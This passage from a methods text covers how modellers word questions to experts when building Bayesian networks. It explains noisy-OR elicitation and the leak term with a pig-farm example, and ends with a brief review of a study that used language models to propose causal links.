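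One of the printed questions was how likely a pig was to show tear marks "as a result of a conjunctivitis", an inflammation of the eye. This wording defines the sign by its cause, so it excludes tear marks caused by dust. Such a definition can be legitimate, but a vet on a farm sees only the marks. "Shows tear marks, whatever the cause" would match what the vet can report and avoid prompting a judgement about causes.

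Van der Gaag and colleagues recommend agreeing on the order of related probabilities before asking for numbers, and giving experts at least one reliable figure to start from. Infections both produce these signs and indicate them, so the causal and evidential readings lead to the same order. The agreement about order therefore does not show that the specialists read the questions evidentially. An entry like the one about antibiotics, where the readings conflict, would have been a better test.

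### Asking about several causes

When an effect has many causes, an expert can judge each cause separately and combine the judgements with the noisy-OR rule. For ten causes, the expert then gives 11 numbers instead of 1,024. Ten are for the listed causes, and one, called the leak, covers everything the network does not list.

In the lecture slides *“Canonical” Models*, Drużdżel distinguishes two questions that an expert might answer about each cause. In Max Henrion's version, the expert judges how likely the effect is when the cause is present and all the other listed causes are absent, though unlisted causes may still act. In Francisco Díez's version, the expert judges how likely the effect is when the cause is present and every other cause, listed or unlisted, is absent.

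Suppose a network lists swine flu, lungworm and dusty feed as causes of coughing on a farm. Each has a 50% chance of being enough by itself, and unlisted causes produce coughing on 20% of farms. Díez's question about swine flu then has the answer 50%. Henrion's has the answer

1 − (1 − 0.20) × (1 − 0.50) = 60%

because on some farms something unlisted makes the pigs cough. Either answer leads to the same table if the modeller uses the right formula. Write L for the leak, w for an answer to Díez's question and p for an answer to Henrion's. With several causes present, the probability of the effect is

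1 − (1 − L) × (1 − w₁) × (1 − w₂) × …

To get w from an answer to Henrion's question, the modeller uses the formula for causal power, which removes the leak:

w = (p − L) / (1 − L)

Mixing up the two questions distorts the table:

| Listed causes present | Correct probability of coughing | Expert answers Henrion's question, modeller treats it as Díez's | Expert answers Díez's question, modeller treats it as Henrion's |
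|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| One | 60% | 68% | 50% |
| Two | 80% | 87% | 69% |
| Three | 90% | 95% | 80% |

In the third column, the modeller counts the unlisted causes in each answer and again in the leak. In the last column, the modeller removes a contribution that the expert never included. This second mistake can make a cause seem protective. If each cause had only a 10% chance of being enough by itself, the table would show coughing on 10% of farms with one cause, compared with 20% of farms with none. With two causes the formula would give −1%, an impossible probability that would at least alert the modeller.

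An expert who reads questions causally is likely to make this mistake and answer Henrion's question by reporting how strongly swine flu produces coughing, which is the answer to Díez's. People in Fernbach's experiments gave predictions close to the strength of the cause alone when they should have allowed for other causes. Díez's question therefore suits the way people tend to think, and a causal answer to it is correct.

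A 2004 experiment by Adam Zagorecki and Marek Druzdzel fits this account. When the true probabilities followed the noisy-OR rule, people gave more accurate numbers if they answered noisy-OR questions than if they judged every table entry directly. Díez's question also seemed to produce more accurate numbers than Henrion's. The experiment measured overall accuracy, so the advantage may have come from some other feature of the question. The experiment also does not show that noisy-OR questions would improve accuracy when causes interact.

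Henrion's question has the practical advantage that a modeller can answer it from farm records, by finding farms that have swine flu but neither lungworm nor dusty feed and counting how many have coughing pigs. No farm's records can show that every unlisted cause was absent. If good records exist, the modeller can take p and L from them and calculate w.

The rule has worked well in some real networks. Henrion compared its probabilities with an expert's judgements for all eight combinations of three causes, and found almost identical numbers. For an effect with several levels, the rule required 10 judgements instead of 54. *An Empirical Study of the Use of the Noisy-Or Model* notes that although the rule was popular, there was little evidence about how it affected a network's performance. Comparisons with fully assessed networks have mostly found a small effect, but careless use of the rule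 can make a network substantially less accurate.

Unlisted causes must also be independent of the listed ones. If farms with dusty feed also tend to have poor ventilation, which the network leaves out, coughing will be more common on those farms than dust alone can explain. Díez's question excludes the effect of ventilation, and the leak includes only its average effect on farms without any listed cause. The table will therefore understate the probability of coughing on dusty farms, even if the expert answers perfectly.

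### Causes that work together

Drury, Barons and Smith (2025) argue in *Surjective Independence of Causal Influences for Local Bayesian Network Structures* that causes in real systems are often not independent enough for rules such as noisy-OR. They propose grouping causes that share a mechanism. Causes may interact within a group, but the groups act independently of one another.

One of their examples is that either heavy rain or strong wind can reduce foraging by honeybees. Suppose that each has an 80% chance of keeping a hive's bees at home. Noisy-OR treats these as two separate chances, which gives 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 96% on a day with both. If both act through the same mechanism, and whatever makes the bees fly in the rain also makes them fly in the wind, the probability stays at 80%. The expert then supplies one number for rain and wind as a group instead of one for each.

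Experts can explain in ordinary language which causes belong together and whether one cause is enough or several are needed. Drury and colleagues expect this to be easier than judging many probabilities. But the mechanism shared by a group of causes may not correspond to anything observable, so a question about its probability may have no clear meaning. They therefore suggest starting with simple logical rules within each group and adding uncertainty only where an expert finds those rules unrealistic. They have not yet built a complete network this way and compared it with an existing one.

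Their questions ask what a group of causes needs in order to produce an effect, so they call for causal answers. Such answers are appropriate when the network includes the common causes. If one is missing, this wording doesn't prevent errors, because the expert describes how a mechanism works without considering which cases tend to have it.

### Working in groups

*BARD* (Nicholson, Korb and colleagues, 2020) describes an online system that helps people with little training build a Bayesian network together. It adapts the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and then revise their own. A group works through six steps: studying the problem, choosing variables, drawing arrows, filling in the probability tables, trying out the network on particular situations and writing a report. At each step, members work alone before seeing one another's work, and a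 facilitator then assembles the group's version.

For each table entry, BARD displays the state of every parent and prompts analysts to say how likely each outcome is, either in percentages or in words. The display doesn't specify whether someone observed a state such as "testing performed = true" or brought it about.

Two experiments compared BARD with other ways of solving probability problems, and independent raters scored the participants' reports. In the first, 29 people using a version for individuals did substantially better than 30 who had general training in reasoning and ordinary office software. In the second, groups using BARD did better than individuals using other tools, including methods based on frequencies, but this comparison cannot separate the effect of BARD from the effect of working together. A larger share of people also dropped out of the comparison condition, where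 23 of 44 finished, compared with 145 of 198 in the BARD groups.

The scores covered whole reports about assigned problems, so they do not show whether BARD makes experts' conditional probabilities more accurate or less causal. Group discussion helps most when people make different mistakes. If all eight members of a group read a question about antibiotics as asking what effect the drugs have, they may quickly agree on 5%.

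BARD encourages analysts to write down their reasons, which could reveal that they have read a conditional probability causally. "Antibiotics clear up infections" supports an answer about an intervention, while "farmers use them when pigs are ill" supports a conditional probability. A facilitator who sees only the first kind of reason should ask what the group thinks about farms that already use antibiotics. This check is plausible, but the experiments did not test it.

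### Keeping the two judgements apart

It may be safest to ask for both numbers. A modeller could tell the vet that one question is about farms that already use antibiotics and the other is about starting treatment on a farm chosen at random, then record the answers separately. An expert who knows that antibiotics work can express that in the second answer and has less reason to put it into the conditional probability. If the two answers are the same, the modeller can ask why. They should be the same when nothing else links treatment with coughing, but the expert may also have missed the difference between the questions.

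The wording should match the number the modeller wants. "Among farms where" and "of the patients who have" refer to existing cases. "If you give", "leads to" and "as a result of" suggest an action or a cause, so they belong in questions about interventions. The experiments on conditional statements found that "if" by itself is ambiguous.

Training could use an example with known counts, such as the barometer, in which the two answers are 68% and 19%. Renooij recommends having experts practise on events whose frequencies they can check, and warning them about common biases, though only because knowing about a bias might help to counteract it. Such practice would show whether an expert can tell the two questions apart before the modeller relies on the answers. It is unknown whether the skill would carry over to hundreds of entries late in a long interview.

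### Language models as experts

Some researchers now use language models in place of human experts. In *Can LLMs Assist Expert Elicitation for Probabilistic Causal Modeling?*, Shaposhnyk, Zahorska and Yanushkevich (2025) used GPT-4o and Claude to draw a network about sleep and health. One model proposed 12 causal links, and the other reviewed them and confirmed 10. The models supplied the links but not the conditional probabilities, so the study does not measure how accurately language models judge those probabilities.

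The resulting network had lower entropy than networks built by people or by statistical methods, meaning its probabilities were less evenly spread over the possible outcomes. Lower entropy indicates greater confidence but not necessarily greater accuracy, since a network that gives an outcome a 99% probability has lower entropy than one that gives it 60%, even if the outcome occurs in 60% of cases. To test language models as a source of conditional probabilities, researchers would need to compare the models' answers with known frequencies in both directions, as Burns and Pearl did with students, and include cases where the causal and evidential answers differ.
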